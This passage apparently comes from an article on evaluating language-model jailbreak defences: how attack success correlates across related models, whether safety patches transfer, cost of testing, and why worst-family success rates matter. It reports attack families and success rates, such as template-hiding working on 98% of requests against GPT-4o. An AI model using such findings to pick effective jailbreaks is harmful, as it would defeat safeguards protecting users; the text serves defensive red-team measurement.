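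These models still had a lot in common. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. The automated judge also missed many refusals, and a human check lowered the estimated average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. But when two of the researchers labelled answers from four of the models, those from the same pretraining run still matched more closely.

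The 0.984 suggests that retraining the same patch on the same base model may give a similar vulnerability profile, though the two safety trainings differed only in the order of the examples. The 0.811 suggests that a side effect measured on one model may not hold for the next, even if the company uses the same data and patch.

That is an inference, because Chang and colleagues measured how vulnerable models were but did not test patches. A patch might change different models in the same way even if they start with different weaknesses. This doesn't always happen, since Meng and colleagues found that the same safety defence increased one privacy risk by 28% on Llama 3.2 1B but reduced it by 9% and 3% on two other models.

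Perhaps developers could predict how a patch will behave on a new model from its behaviour on similar ones. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested a version of this idea on 79 models, including some large commercial ones, in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They gave the models the same prompts, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to measure how different the models were.

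One study tested a defence that placed a single example of an attack and a refusal before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers picked the best of 220 examples, then tried it on 30 other models with 550 attacks. The defence reduced attack success less on models that behaved less like the one it was chosen for. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and the reduction in attack success was −0.68.

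In practice, taking the defence from the most similar model reduced attack success by only two percentage points more than taking it from another model by the same provider. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the judge checked only for refusal phrases. Helm and colleagues also measured overall benefit, not side effects on particular families, and changing a prompt is very different from retraining a model. Similarity could help a developer choose which patch to try first, but the new model would still need its own test.

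Such a test need not be expensive if the prompts are fixed. Running 20 attacks with 820 prompts each on 11 versions of the model (the original, five patched models and five controls) would require about 180,000 answers. Helm and colleagues' main experiment and its controls cost about $1,000 for about 1.5 million model calls. Searching for new attacks against every version and paying people to check answers would probably cost much more.

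### The average and the worst family

The results should include both the average success rate and the rate for the family of attacks that succeeds most often. The average is useful for tracking ordinary misuse if the mix of attacks in the test resembles the mix people use. It is also more precise, because it draws on all the prompts. But it can hide a high success rate for one family, which is the family a determined attacker would choose.

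Luo and Han tested two attacks on GPT-4o, with 36 tries per request for each. Translating requests into other languages never worked, while hiding them in a template worked on 98% of requests. The average success rate of 49% poorly describes the model's protection against either attack.

The worst family's measured rate is also likely to be too high, because a family can come out worst partly by chance. If 20 families all truly succeed 5% of the time and the developer tests each with 100 prompts, the worst will typically appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Likewise, if the developer picks out the family with the largest rise after a patch, the measured rise is likely to be too high. The developer can use one set of prompts to find the family and a fresh set to measure it. When Chang and colleagues identified each model's most effective prompts, they similarly used half of the answers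 to choose the prompts and the other half to measure how well they worked.
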